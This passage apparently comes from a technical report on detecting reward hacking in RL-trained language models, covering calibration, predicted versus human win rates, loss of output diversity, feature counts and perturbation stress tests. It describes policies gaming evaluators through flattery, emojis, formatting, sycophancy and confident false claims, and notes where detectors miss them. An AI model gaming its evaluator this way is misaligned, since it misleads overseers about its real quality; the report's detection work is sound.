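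Confidence also rises when the evaluator makes almost no mistakes. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with known answers. Its average confidence on a separate maths competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of its ECE that comes from overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They argue that overconfidence follows from the objective, because a policy can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on one correct reply. They conclude from their proof that every optimal policy does this, which is too strong, since spreading probability over several correct replies earns the same reward. The observed rise still makes confidence harder to use as an alarm, because it occurred without a faulty evaluator to exploit. The rise is closely related to the fall in policy entropy, which the next section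 covers.

ECE can even improve while confidence gets worse. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They then tested it on those questions and on six other datasets:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
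| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, training for correctness alone reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.53 to 0.37. But the trained model's ECE, Brier score and AUC were exactly those of a model that always states 100% confidence. ECE fell only because more of the answers were right. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose. A team should therefore also track average confidence on wrong answers, which doesn't fall just because the model gets more questions right.

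The result also suggests that confidence has little room to rise. The base model's average confidence was probably already about 93%, judging by its accuracy and ECE. A product that has had several rounds of post-training may start even closer to 100%, in which case a later exploit could not raise its confidence much.

### What happens when training rewards calibration

In the last row of the table, the model had to state a confidence q with each answer, and its reward was

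correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell by less than a point compared with ordinary training.

If the reward used the logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome instead of the squared error, an answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. The model could then exploit the calibration reward by giving wrong answers and reporting no confidence in them. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) derives conditions under which a reward encourages both calibration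 and accuracy.

Once a team rewards a model for calibration, good calibration on the training task is weaker evidence that nothing else has gone wrong. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, expected calibration error was seven times as high on the other datasets as on HotpotQA, the training task. Tests of a model trained this way should therefore include tasks outside its training.

### Whether confidence shifts before exploitation

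No study appears to show that the policy's calibration changes before exploitation begins. The closest direct test, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026), rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers, with a smaller bonus for confident language. After 750 training steps, expected calibration error (ECE) on 1,000 multiple-choice questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that large would arise by chance about 38% of the time. Sahoo measured ECE only before and after training, so the test could not have shown whether calibration changed before exploitation began.

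The lack of a clear effect is hard to interpret. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suggests that this resistance weakened the effect of the reward. The test questions also didn't include a user's opinion, so a model could learn to agree with users and still be well calibrated on them. A better test would include every question twice, once alone and once with a wrong suggestion, and track the model's confidence in both versions throughout training.

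More evidence on timing comes from runs in which the policy's own certainty is the reward. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model for giving the same answer as the majority of its own attempts. At first it improved as fast as a model trained on the true answers, but later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. This happened after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings they found. They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using a related reward for certainty. In 22 cases, training only made the model more certain of its initial answer, whether right or wrong, so rising confidence did not distinguish good runs from bad ones.

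*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with three Qwen3 models that also tracked the share of majority answers that were correct. This share fell steadily before performance dropped sharply, and removing the wrong majority answers kept training stable. The order of events suggests that labelling a sample of the evaluator's verdicts could give early warning. However, the evaluator here was the policy itself, so a fall in its accuracy was also a fall in the policy's accuracy on its training problems. With a separate evaluator, the two accuracies could change at different times.

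### Comparing predicted and actual win rates

The evaluator's calibration is more closely tied to exploitation than the model's is, because exploitation depends on the evaluator's errors. When the evaluator is a reward model, the simplest check compares replies from a new and an old release of the trained model to the same prompts. The predicted win rate is the average Bradley-Terry probability that people will prefer the new reply.

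Suppose the reward model predicts that the new release will win 70% of comparisons, but blind raters prefer it in 52%. The new release may be slightly better, but the reward model overstates its win rate by 18 percentage points. If every pair had the same difference in scores, the reward model would score the new release 0.85 higher, while a lead of only 0.08 would match the raters' choices.

By the sample-size formula used earlier for audits, about 60 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting this 18-point gap, while showing that a 52% win rate differs from 50% takes about 4,900. A team can therefore learn that its evaluator overestimates the win rate long before it can tell whether the new release is better.

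The predicted win rate must be the average of the predicted win probabilities, not the share of pairs won. If a reward model scores every new reply 0.1 points higher than the old one, the new release wins 100% of pairs, but its predicted win rate is only 52.5%. Meta's reward-model win rates, including the high one for its failed release V12, are the share of pairs in which the new reply scores higher, so they aren't directly comparable with human win rates. Careless raters can also create a gap between predicted and human win rates, because random errors pull the measured rate towards 50%.

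Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, made this comparison using Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between replies from two anonymous models. They converted the models' Arena ratings into an expected human win rate P, calculated a reward model's predicted win rate P̂ on 805 prompts, and defined the mismatch as

|P̂ − P| / max(P, 1 − P).

The denominator is the largest possible gap for a given P, so the example above has a mismatch of 0.18/0.52 = 0.35. Zhu and colleagues tested five reward models on a preference-optimised version of Google's Gemma 2, with GPT-4o-mini as its opponent. Four had mismatches between 0.51 and 0.64, which means they overstated Gemma's win rate by at least 25 percentage points. The fifth had a mismatch of 0.16.

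This pair was chosen because it had the largest mismatch, so the figures describe a bad case. The human votes also came from different prompts than the reward-model scores. Still, the models that the reward models overrated had all been through preference optimisation, which is the pattern exploitation would produce. The comparison covers finished models, so it doesn't show when the mismatch began.

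### Calibration on the policy's own outputs

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured an evaluator's calibration throughout training, on the answers the policy was producing at the time. The evaluator, a model built by their company, estimates the probability that a maths answer is correct without seeing the reference answer. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then left it unchanged while they trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps. They also scored every answer against the answer key, but did not use those scores as a reward.

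The judge's expected calibration error (ECE) over the 25,600 training answers was 0.074. Its average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign of exploitation. A second judge, which used the same underlying model but took its probabilities from the next token, had an ECE of 0.141, and its average score stayed 9 to 13 points below the true accuracy. On held-out problems, the policy trained with the first judge improved by 4.7 points and the policy trained with the second by 3.4. Each policy was trained only once, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

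A constant error in the evaluator's scores does little harm here because Agnihotri and Kapoor used GRPO, which compares each reply only with other replies to the same prompt. Errors that favour some replies over others, or that grow as the policy changes, do matter.

The judge became overconfident when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained on problems that the policy mostly failed. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. The likely cause was the harder mix of problems rather than exploitation, because the judge accepted 9 to 10% of wrong answers throughout the run and the policy improved slightly on held-out problems. Calibration also depended on the subject. Answers that the judge rated above 0.9 were right 87% of the time in maths but 74% in coding. A change in users' requests can therefore look like a change in the evaluator, so a team should compare calibration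 over time within each type of request and at similar difficulty. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers when the mix changes.

### Meta's reward models on new data

Meta has published a rare record of how an evaluator performs on data collected after its training. Nie and colleagues trained four successive reward models for the company's AI characters, each on all the comparisons collected up to a certain date in 2024. They tested each model on four batches of data. The first number in each cell is accuracy on replies in recorded conversations (static data), and the second is accuracy on conversations annotators held themselves (interactive data). Guessing would give 0.50.

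| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 0.725 / 0.608 | 0.572 / 0.503 | 0.558 / 0.500 | 0.575 / 0.513 |
| October | 0.715 / 0.634 | 0.721 / 0.644 | 0.557 / 0.510 | 0.555 / 0.521 |
| November | 0.732 / 0.645 | 0.743 / 0.624 | 0.725 / 0.628 | 0.619 / 0.546 |
| December | 0.742 / 0.644 | 0.735 / 0.631 | 0.754 / 0.648 | 0.742 / 0.669 |

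On the newest batch in its training data, each model had an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.74 on static data and 0.61 to 0.67 on interactive data. On later batches, accuracy fell to about 0.55 to 0.62 on static data and 0.50 to 0.55 on interactive data. Testing on old data did not reveal this drop. For example, the November model scored 0.732 on September's static comparisons but 0.619 on December's.

The loss does not look like gradual ageing, because the September model had already fallen to 0.572 on the October static batch and did no worse in December. Nie and colleagues think each batch contains fairly distinct preference patterns. Changes in the policy may contribute to these differences, but so may changes in the users, the characters or the conversations Meta chose to annotate.

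Noise in the labels also limits measured accuracy. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair, then trained a reward model on one randomly chosen label per pair. In testing, the model agreed with 60% of labels chosen the same way, but with 71% of the labels on which all three annotators agreed. A new batch with more close calls would therefore lower measured accuracy even if the reward model had not got worse.

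These accuracy figures do not show whether the reward models were well calibrated. A reward model that is right 57% of the time is well calibrated if it predicts preferences with about 57% confidence, but badly overconfident if it predicts them with 80% confidence. Meta could check this by comparing the models' predicted probabilities with the annotators' choices in each new batch.

An evaluator with low accuracy on new data will often reward the worse of two replies, which leaves room for exploitation but does not show that the policy is exploiting it. Exploitation requires errors that consistently favour something the policy can produce more of. Random errors push the policy in no particular direction and mostly waste training. Agnihotri and Kapoor included a run in which a coin flip decided each reward, and the policy's accuracy changed by only 0.65 points, well within the noise.

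The pairs that the evaluator gets wrong can reveal a systematic bias. Suppose it ranks 400 of 1,000 pairs differently from annotators, and in 280 of those it scores the longer reply higher. If annotators have no preference about length, random errors would favour the longer reply in about 200. The excess shows that the evaluator overrates length, at least on these pairs. If the policy's replies also get longer from one release to the next without raters liking them more, the policy is probably exploiting that error.

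## Loss of output diversity

A model that grows more confident usually also grows more repetitive. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the models whose outputs narrowed most during training were also the worst calibrated. Teams can measure this narrowing without labels, which makes it a convenient warning sign. But outputs also narrow when the evaluator is accurate, so a drop in diversity is weak evidence of exploitation unless a team can find its cause.

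### Four measures of diversity

Policy entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are when it picks the next token (a word or word fragment). For one pick it is

H = −Σ p ln p,

summed over all possible tokens, and policy entropy is the average over the model's replies. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, and a 90–10 split gives 0.33. The quantity exp(H) is easier to read, because it is the effective number of choices: 2 in the even case and 1.4 in the uneven one. RL code already computes the probabilities, so logging entropy costs almost nothing.

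Replies can differ even when entropy per token is low. At an average of 0.07 per token, a 500-token reply has a total entropy of 35, equivalent to a choice among more than a quadrillion equally likely replies, though most of them may differ only in wording. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measures token-level and whole-output diversity separately and finds that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect them differently.

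The other three measures use sampled text:

- Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number of n-word sequences.
- Similarity within a prompt is the average similarity between pairs of replies to the same prompt. The comparison can use shared words, numerical representations of meaning, or a judge that decides whether two replies give the same answer.
- Similarity across prompts is the same average for replies to different prompts.

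Suppose a team asks two releases what to cook and samples four replies from each:

| Release | Replies | Distinct-1 | Pairs suggesting the same dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Make lentil soup tonight; Make fried rice tonight; Make fish tacos tonight; Make mushroom pasta tonight | 10/16 = 0.63 | 0 of 6 |
| B | Make lentil soup tonight; Simmer lentils in broth; Try a lentil soup; Cook lentils with stock | 13/16 = 0.81 | 6 of 6 |

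Release B has only one idea but scores as more varied on distinct-1. Policy entropy can mislead in the same way because it includes uncertainty about wording. Distinct-n also tends to fall as replies get longer, because long texts reuse common words. A team should therefore compare excerpts of equal length.

Scoring replies one at a time won't reveal a loss of diversity, because a model that always suggests lentil soup may be making a good suggestion each time. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell 6.5-fold.

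Similar replies to the same prompt are often desirable. If the correct answers to two sums are 12 and 35, a model that always answers correctly gives identical replies to each sum and different replies across the two. If it starts opening every reply with the same compliment, its replies to different prompts also become more similar.

Eight replies to each of 200 prompts give 5,600 within-prompt pairs, few enough to compare automatically. Repeated sampling also works for agents. *ENVS* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, samples eight actions in each of 54 situations and computes the entropy of the action type and approximate screen position. An agent trained with online RL had lower entropy than the base policy, while one trained by imitation on a broader set of actions had higher entropy. Eight samples can show at most eight effective choices, so a team should keep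 the number of samples fixed when comparing releases.

### Why a correct evaluator narrows outputs

Suppose a model asked to name a bakery is equally likely to suggest any of ten names. People prefer one name to each of the others in 55% of comparisons, and the evaluator correctly scores it 0.2 points higher. Training magnifies this small advantage, as repeated selection does. With a KL penalty of weight 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the favoured name's odds by exp(0.2/0.05) ≈ 55 and suggests it 86% of the time. The evaluator's scores are accurate and the average suggestion is slightly better, but a user who asks again will usually get the same name.

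Individual updates can narrow or widen the model's output distribution. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives an approximate rule for which will happen. Rewarding a token lowers the entropy H of the distribution it was sampled from if the token's probability is above exp(−H), and raises it if the probability is below. Penalising a token does the opposite. With three tokens at 80%, 15% and 5%, the threshold is 54%, so rewarding the most likely token narrows the distribution and rewarding either of the others widens it. A competent model's likely tokens are usually the right ones, and it samples them most, so training tends to narrow the distribution. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a similar account for whole replies, in which entropy falls when likely replies earn the reward and rises when unlikely ones do.

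Hao and colleagues also trained one model only on its correct answers and another only on its incorrect ones. Entropy collapsed quickly in the first model and stayed high in the second. A company that retrains its model to imitate replies that users approved of, and never trains against the rest, should therefore expect its outputs to become less diverse even if its users judge well.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) explains how a loss of output diversity can spread from one prompt to another. A model's internal representations of different texts often point in similar directions. In Pythia-2.8B, their average cosine similarity was 0.61, where 1 means the same direction. An update that makes a token more likely in one context therefore tends to make it more likely in others.

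Tomihari trained this model with GRPO, treating scores from an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as ground truth. Reward rose while the entropy of the first token fell, and sampled replies became more alike in meaning and style. First-token entropy was 1.52 after training on the high-reward part of the data and 2.44 after training on the low-reward part. The original model partly caught up when it could write many replies and keep the best, which suggests that training had partly concentrated probability on good replies the model could already write. Without a second measure of quality, though, the experiment can't rule out some exploitation of ArmoRM's errors.

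An exploit adds to this ordinary narrowing. The best dinner suggestion and the best answer to a tax question have little in common, but if the evaluator overrates compliments, a model that exploits it will add them to both. Exploitation should therefore raise similarity across prompts more than real improvement does. None of the experiments in this section tests this by comparing across-prompt similarity in exploiting and healthy runs.

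### How far healthy runs narrow

Loss of diversity after RLHF was well documented by 2023. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on summarisation and instruction following. The RLHF models handled unfamiliar prompts better, but their outputs were much less varied. The loss was clearest among replies to the same prompt, though it also appeared across prompts on some measures. Similar outputs, whether to the same prompt or to different ones, therefore do not by themselves show that a model is exploiting its evaluator, since it may have adopted a uniform style that people like.

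In maths and coding, where programs can check the answers, entropy and performance are closely linked. Cui and colleagues, in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), trained eleven models from four families with three RL methods and no KL penalty. Performance R followed

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Performance rises as the effective number of choices falls, up to a limit of b − a when entropy reaches zero. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. An alarm set to go off when entropy had halved would have fired early in a typical run, while the model was still improving.

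The formula allows a more specific check of whether accuracy rises as much as expected when entropy falls. Suppose a team fits a = 0.5 and b = 1.2 during a period when the model is improving by a trusted measure. If entropy then falls from 0.5 to 0.2, accuracy should rise from 0.38 to 0.59. If accuracy reaches only 0.50, it has improved less than the drop in entropy predicts. This check needs a trusted measure of accuracy, and nobody appears to have tested it as an alarm. It also assumes that the relation holds outside the period used for fitting, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* describes conflicting findings on whether entropy affects performance at all.

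Hao and colleagues criticise that work's estimate of how much each update changes entropy. In their tests on three models, the estimate's correlation with the actual change was between 0.00 and 0.05, compared with about 0.4 for their own estimate. This is a reason not to use the older estimate to predict the next drop in entropy, but it doesn't contradict the fitted curve.

Healthy narrowing also occurs in longer tasks. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a coding agent's entropy declined steadily while its reward rose from 0.35 and then levelled off. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports that entropy falls faster on prompts similar to the training data, and *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a related difference to identify problems a model has trained on. An anchor set should therefore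 contain both familiar and unfamiliar prompts, with results reported separately for each group.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu et al., 2025) treats exploitation and lost diversity as two separate limits on training. The ByteDance team used models of about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters. In an early run, overall test scores peaked near step 3,500 and then declined, while entropy fell continuously. Coding scores, which depended on running the programs, kept improving. Falling entropy therefore accompanied both real progress and damage.

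The team found the exploitation by reading the model's outputs. For about 90% of the newly collected prompts, the evaluator rated the model's output above a reference answer that was supposed to be hard to beat. Many of these outputs were worse than the reference, and exploitation was more frequent and severe at higher scores. Shen and colleagues say that repeated rounds of RLHF can reduce exploitation but that the loss of diversity remains. A company that updates its reward model every cycle may therefore fix the evaluator while the model's outputs continue to become less diverse.

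### What failing runs look like

Verma's catalogue includes a search agent, built on a 4-billion-parameter model, whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, equivalent to a drop from 1.21 to 1.07 effective choices per token. The agent's attempts at each question became so similar that they earned similar rewards, and learning stalled. The reward could look flat but acceptable throughout. Verma attributes the problem to lost exploration rather than an exploit. Only the first and last entropy values come from the log, and the plotted curve between them is interpolated, so the run can't show how much warning the fall in entropy would have given.

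Low entropy was harmless or even helpful in some of Verma's other runs. In a later version of the search agent, entropy drifted down from about 0.73 to 0.64 while accuracy on two sets of simple questions rose by 8.4 and 5.6 points. In four further runs, the number of search steps per question jumped and became erratic about 15 training steps before the reward fell, a warning sign that an alarm for falling diversity would have missed.

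Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, offer a direct comparison between failing and healthy runs. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 6,753 programming problems. The healthy runs earned reward by passing test cases. The others earned it through one of four measures of the model's own certainty, which can rise without better programs. After 100 steps the difference was large:

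| Measure | Near the start | Test-case reward | Certainty rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.10–0.21 |
| Reply length in tokens | 7,300 | 5,300 | 731–1,049 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.017–0.030 |

With certainty rewards, accuracy on a separate coding benchmark peaked at 15–17% between steps 30 and 50 and then declined, falling to 9.3% in one run. With rewards from test cases, accuracy was 15.4% at step 100. The pattern also appeared in two larger models.

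Entropy separates these runs so well partly because the certainty rewards favor something close to low entropy, so the experiment is little evidence of whether entropy would reveal flattery or padding. The separation also came late. In one failing run, accuracy peaked around step 40, and entropy was still about 0.76–0.80 in training resumed from its step-50 checkpoint. The most accurate healthy run, which reused each batch of replies three times, ended with an entropy of 0.66 and an accuracy of 17.7%. Any threshold high enough to catch the failing run near its peak would also have flagged this healthy run.

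Replies became too short in some runs and too long in others. With 8 or 12 sampled replies per problem, the certainty rewards led to short answers. With 16, three of the four rewards led to answers close to the 8,192-token limit, according to the appendix, although the main text reports short answers at that setting. Entropy fell almost to zero in the runs with long answers too. An alarm on reply length therefore needs an upper and a lower threshold.

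Jin and colleagues also tested whether narrowed models could recover. They took checkpoints from the certainty runs and trained them on test cases for 40 more steps. For one certainty reward, the checkpoint from step 50 reached 15.1% accuracy, but the one from step 105 reached only 12.0%. For another, the late checkpoint reached 14.8%, almost as high as the early one. Both late checkpoints started with entropy of about 0.13 or 0.14, so entropy alone didn't predict which would recover. A team that starts each cycle from the last policy should keep an earlier, more varied checkpoint in case the latest one can't recover.

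Some exploits make text look more varied. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a model trained on its own verdicts about its stories began inserting stray symbols and foreign-language tokens. Its repetition score rose from 11.51 to 13.58, while a model trained with the paper's alternative method scored 7.52. But the stray tokens create new word sequences, which would raise distinct-n.

Rewarding a model for diversity gives it another way to exploit its evaluator. Verma added an entropy bonus and found that a large one led the model to produce incoherent text, while a small one failed to stop the collapse. To reduce this risk, *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) caps its diversity bonus and gives it only for correct solutions.

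### Losing rare answers without an evaluator

Outputs can also narrow when no evaluator is involved. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text and trained each later generation on text written by the previous one. Later generations predicted real text less accurately. They call this model collapse and argue that rare content disappears first. Keeping a tenth of the original text in each generation's training data greatly reduced the loss of accuracy.

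Chance is one cause of lost diversity. If an answer appears in one reply in 5,000 and the next model trains on 2,000 replies, there is a 67% chance that none of them contains it. The next model will then probably produce it even less often.

Sampling settings can speed up the loss of diversity. Many products sample at a temperature below 1, which favours likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.7, the odds between two tokens are raised to the power 1/0.7, so a token to which the model assigns a 10% chance against one alternative appears about 4% of the time. If a model learns to imitate the resulting replies exactly and is sampled at the same temperature, the token will appear about 1% of the time, even though nobody has scored or selected any replies.

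How serious this loss is depends on whether older data are kept. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new synthetic data to the existing data. In its linear-regression model, the error after n generations is n times the first generation's if the data are replaced, but never exceeds π²/6 ≈ 1.64 times the first generation's if they accumulate. Language models in its experiments also avoided collapse when data accumulated. However, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. The two results use different standards, since an error can stay bounded and still be higher than it would be with real data alone.

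### Finding the cause

Before looking for a cause in training, a team should confirm that the sampling temperature and other settings haven't changed, because a lower temperature makes replies less varied without any retraining.

A control branch is the most direct way to separate the effect of the evaluator's selection from the effect of training on the model's own outputs. The team retrains one copy of the model on replies chosen by the evaluator and another on the same number of replies drawn at random from the same logs, including those the evaluator would reject. If the old release had 12 effective dinner suggestions, the random branch has 10 and the selected branch has 4, then self-training removed about two suggestions and selection removed another six. For a policy trained with RL, the random branch still measures the loss from self-training, but the comparison is less exact because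 the two copies learn by different methods.

If a second training run is too expensive, the old release's answers can provide a clue. The team groups them by how common they were and how highly the evaluator scored them, and checks which ones the new release still produces:

| Old answers | Expected after self-training | Expected after selection by the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Common, high score | Survive | Spread |
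| Common, low score | Survive | Decline |
| Rare, high score | Decline | Survive or spread |
| Rare, low score | Decline | Decline |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the causes. Comparing the rare groups requires many samples from both releases, because chance variation in a small sample can be mistaken for a loss of diversity.

If selection is responsible, the model may still have dropped only its worse answers. Blind raters can compare the answers that disappeared with those that replaced them. If the evaluator scores the replacements higher but raters don't prefer them, the model is probably exploiting the evaluator. If raters do prefer them, the loss of variety may still bother users who come for ideas. To measure that, the team has to show raters several replies from each release together, because comparing single replies can't reveal that the model keeps making the same suggestion.

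## Looking directly for exploits

A loss of diversity or a widening gap between two judges can alert a team without showing how the policy earns its score. Other methods look for the exploit itself. The simplest count how often suspected habits appear, so these methods can't find an exploit the team hasn't thought of. Methods that might find an unexpected exploit require more resources, and their results are harder to check.

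### Counting suspected habits

A feature count records how often a property appears in the policy's replies. Typical features are length, lists, emojis, stock phrases, refusals and clarifying questions. A text search can find most of them, so a team can count them in many thousands of replies at every checkpoint, even while a habit is still rare.

Meta also counts features in the training data, which can reveal a problem before the policy changes. Nie and colleagues compare how common each feature is in the replies annotators chose and in those they rejected. They make the same comparison between the candidate replies that enter the next training set and those that don't. They then count each feature in the model's replies after each stage of training, to see which stage made it more or less common. They keep updating the list of features as the model changes.

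An invented example shows what the comparison can reveal:

| Replies | Share with an emoji |
|---|---|
| Chosen by annotators | 30% |
| Rejected by annotators | 28% |
| Accepted for training by the reward model | 45% |
| Rejected by the reward model | 25% |

Annotators hardly care about emojis. The odds that a reply contains one are only 1.1 times as high among the replies they chose as among those they rejected. For the reward model, the odds are 2.5 times as high among the replies it accepted, so it overrates emojis or something that often accompanies them. If 30% of all candidates contain an emoji and the reward model accepts one candidate in four, 45% of the new training examples will contain one. The team can correct this before it trains the next version.

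The accepted and rejected candidates should answer the same prompts. Nie and colleagues found that their reward model gave systematically lower scores in longer conversations. If the prompts differ, a feature common in long conversations would therefore appear to lower scores even if the reward model ignored it.

Meta found several verbal tics in its counts, including "OMG" (4.1%), "LOL" (3.3%) and "mind blown" (3.2%). The team removed such phrases from training examples and prompts, and repetitive phrases in live traffic fell by 60%. Emoji use also spiked around the failed release V12. But Nie and colleagues don't report a lead time or a false-alarm rate for any feature, so the reasons to use this routine are that it takes little effort and that the training data exist before the new policy does.

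A rising count doesn't prove that the evaluator rewards the habit directly. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They conclude that the policy copied and amplified the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Alternatively, the reward model may have given higher scores to an excited tone, which brought emojis with it. Either way, deleting a feature from the evaluator's input may not stop the feature from spreading.

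Some features need an alarm for both increases and decreases. Nie and colleagues noticed that users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and save it for the final answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favours long answers over questions, and a policy trained on its scores may stop asking questions. If an evaluator penalises bad work but ignores questions, the policy can avoid penalties by asking more questions. Refusals can also rise or fall, so it helps to count unnecessary refusals separately from justified ones. Meta's annotators always answer one question about unnecessary refusals and another about templated replies.

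Teams should also count the samples they discard. Training pipelines often drop replies that time out or contain a malformed tool call, meaning the system can't read the model's request to run a program. Suppose a coding agent solves 90% of 500 easy tasks and 30% of 500 hard ones, for a score of 60%. Later it produces malformed calls on 300 of the hard tasks, and the pipeline drops those replies. If its success rates on the remaining tasks stay the same, the score rises to 73%, although the agent now solves 510 tasks instead of 600. Counting the discarded replies as failures gives a score of 51%. Logging discards by reason and task difficulty would expose the problem.

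A team can extend its list by comparing the frequency of every short phrase between two releases. With 100,000 phrases and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, about 1,000 phrases would stand out by chance. The team should therefore find candidates in one sample of replies and confirm them in another.

### Changing the style and scoring again

A perturbation test requires only a suspected type of exploit, such as formatting, not a list of particular habits. The team rewrites a reply in a different style, keeping the content the same, and scores it again. If the score drops sharply, part of the original score came from style.

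Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turn this into a score for each reply. They make five versions with a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings, and keep the length within 5%. They make five more that keep the format but paraphrase the text or extract its main points. If F is the average drop in score when the format changes, and C is the average drop when the wording changes, the test computes

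G = F / (F + C)

and flags the reply if G exceeds about 0.6. For a clear, concise summary in the paper, F was 0.08 and C was 0.15, so G is 0.35. For a repetitive one full of headings and bullet points, F was 0.31 and C was −0.12, so G is 1.6.

The second result shows a flaw in the formula. Akter and colleagues describe G as a number between 0 and 1, but this holds only if neither drop is negative. With F = 0.03 and C = −0.02, G is 3, although neither change matters much. With F = 0.10 and C = −0.12, G is −5, and the test passes a reply that depends heavily on its format. A team should therefore also check F by itself.

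The comparison with paraphrases is also questionable. Akter and colleagues accept a paraphrase only if automated checks find that it means the same as the original. A good evaluator should then give both the same score, so C would be close to zero for good and bad replies alike. Deleting required content, as Fan and Yoon did in their test of medical judges, gives a clearer comparison because it should lower a good evaluator's score.

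Akter and colleagues tested the method by training two sizes of Llama 3 on four tasks, using two training methods and two judges. They sampled replies at ten checkpoints per run, and people labelled 1,200 instances. The full detector combines the perturbation test with a check for invalid reasoning and a tracker for the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings.

The abstract reports a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%, but the detailed results show that these figures are for summarisation with GPT-4 as the judge, the best of eight combinations of task and judge. The ablation results give 71.7% and 75.2% for the full detector on all 1,200 instances. The paper's results for games and simulated robots need even more caution. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reported the same precision, recall and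 number of labelled episodes a year earlier, but it described six other detectors, none of which used perturbations.

The perturbation test works much better on formatting than on other exploits. Akter and colleagues measured the share of cases that each part of the detector caught:

| Exploit | Perturbation test | Correlation tracker | Full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 76% | 48% | 79% |
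| Confident false claims | 14% | 70% | 72% |
| Agreeing with the user | 12% | 67% | 71% |
| Invented citations | 18% | 71% | 75% |

Turning bullet points into paragraphs doesn't remove an invented citation, so the score doesn't change. The tracker catches these cases because people's ratings fall while the judge's do not. It is therefore another comparison with a reference measure, and it needs fresh human ratings.

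The reported early warning also seems to come from the tracker, which raised an alarm a median of three checkpoints before people preferred the new model's replies less than half the time. That threshold is a late marker of decline, because a policy can lose much of its earlier gain before its win rate falls below 50%. Akter and colleagues don't report a separate lead time for the perturbation test.

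The detector reportedly flags 6.2% of healthy replies. If 2% of replies exploit the evaluator, only about one flag in five is correct, so the share of flagged replies is more useful than any single flag. When exploitation rises from zero to 5% of replies, the flagged share should rise from 6.2% to about 9.8%, a difference of three standard errors if the team tests 1,000 replies at each release.

A simpler test is to compare two releases in the same format. Suppose the new release scores 0.72 and the old one 0.64. The team rewrites both sets of replies as plain paragraphs, and they now score 0.65 and 0.63, so formatting accounted for three quarters of the apparent gain. Some of that portion may still be a real improvement, since headings can help readers. Blind ratings of the original and plain versions would show how much.

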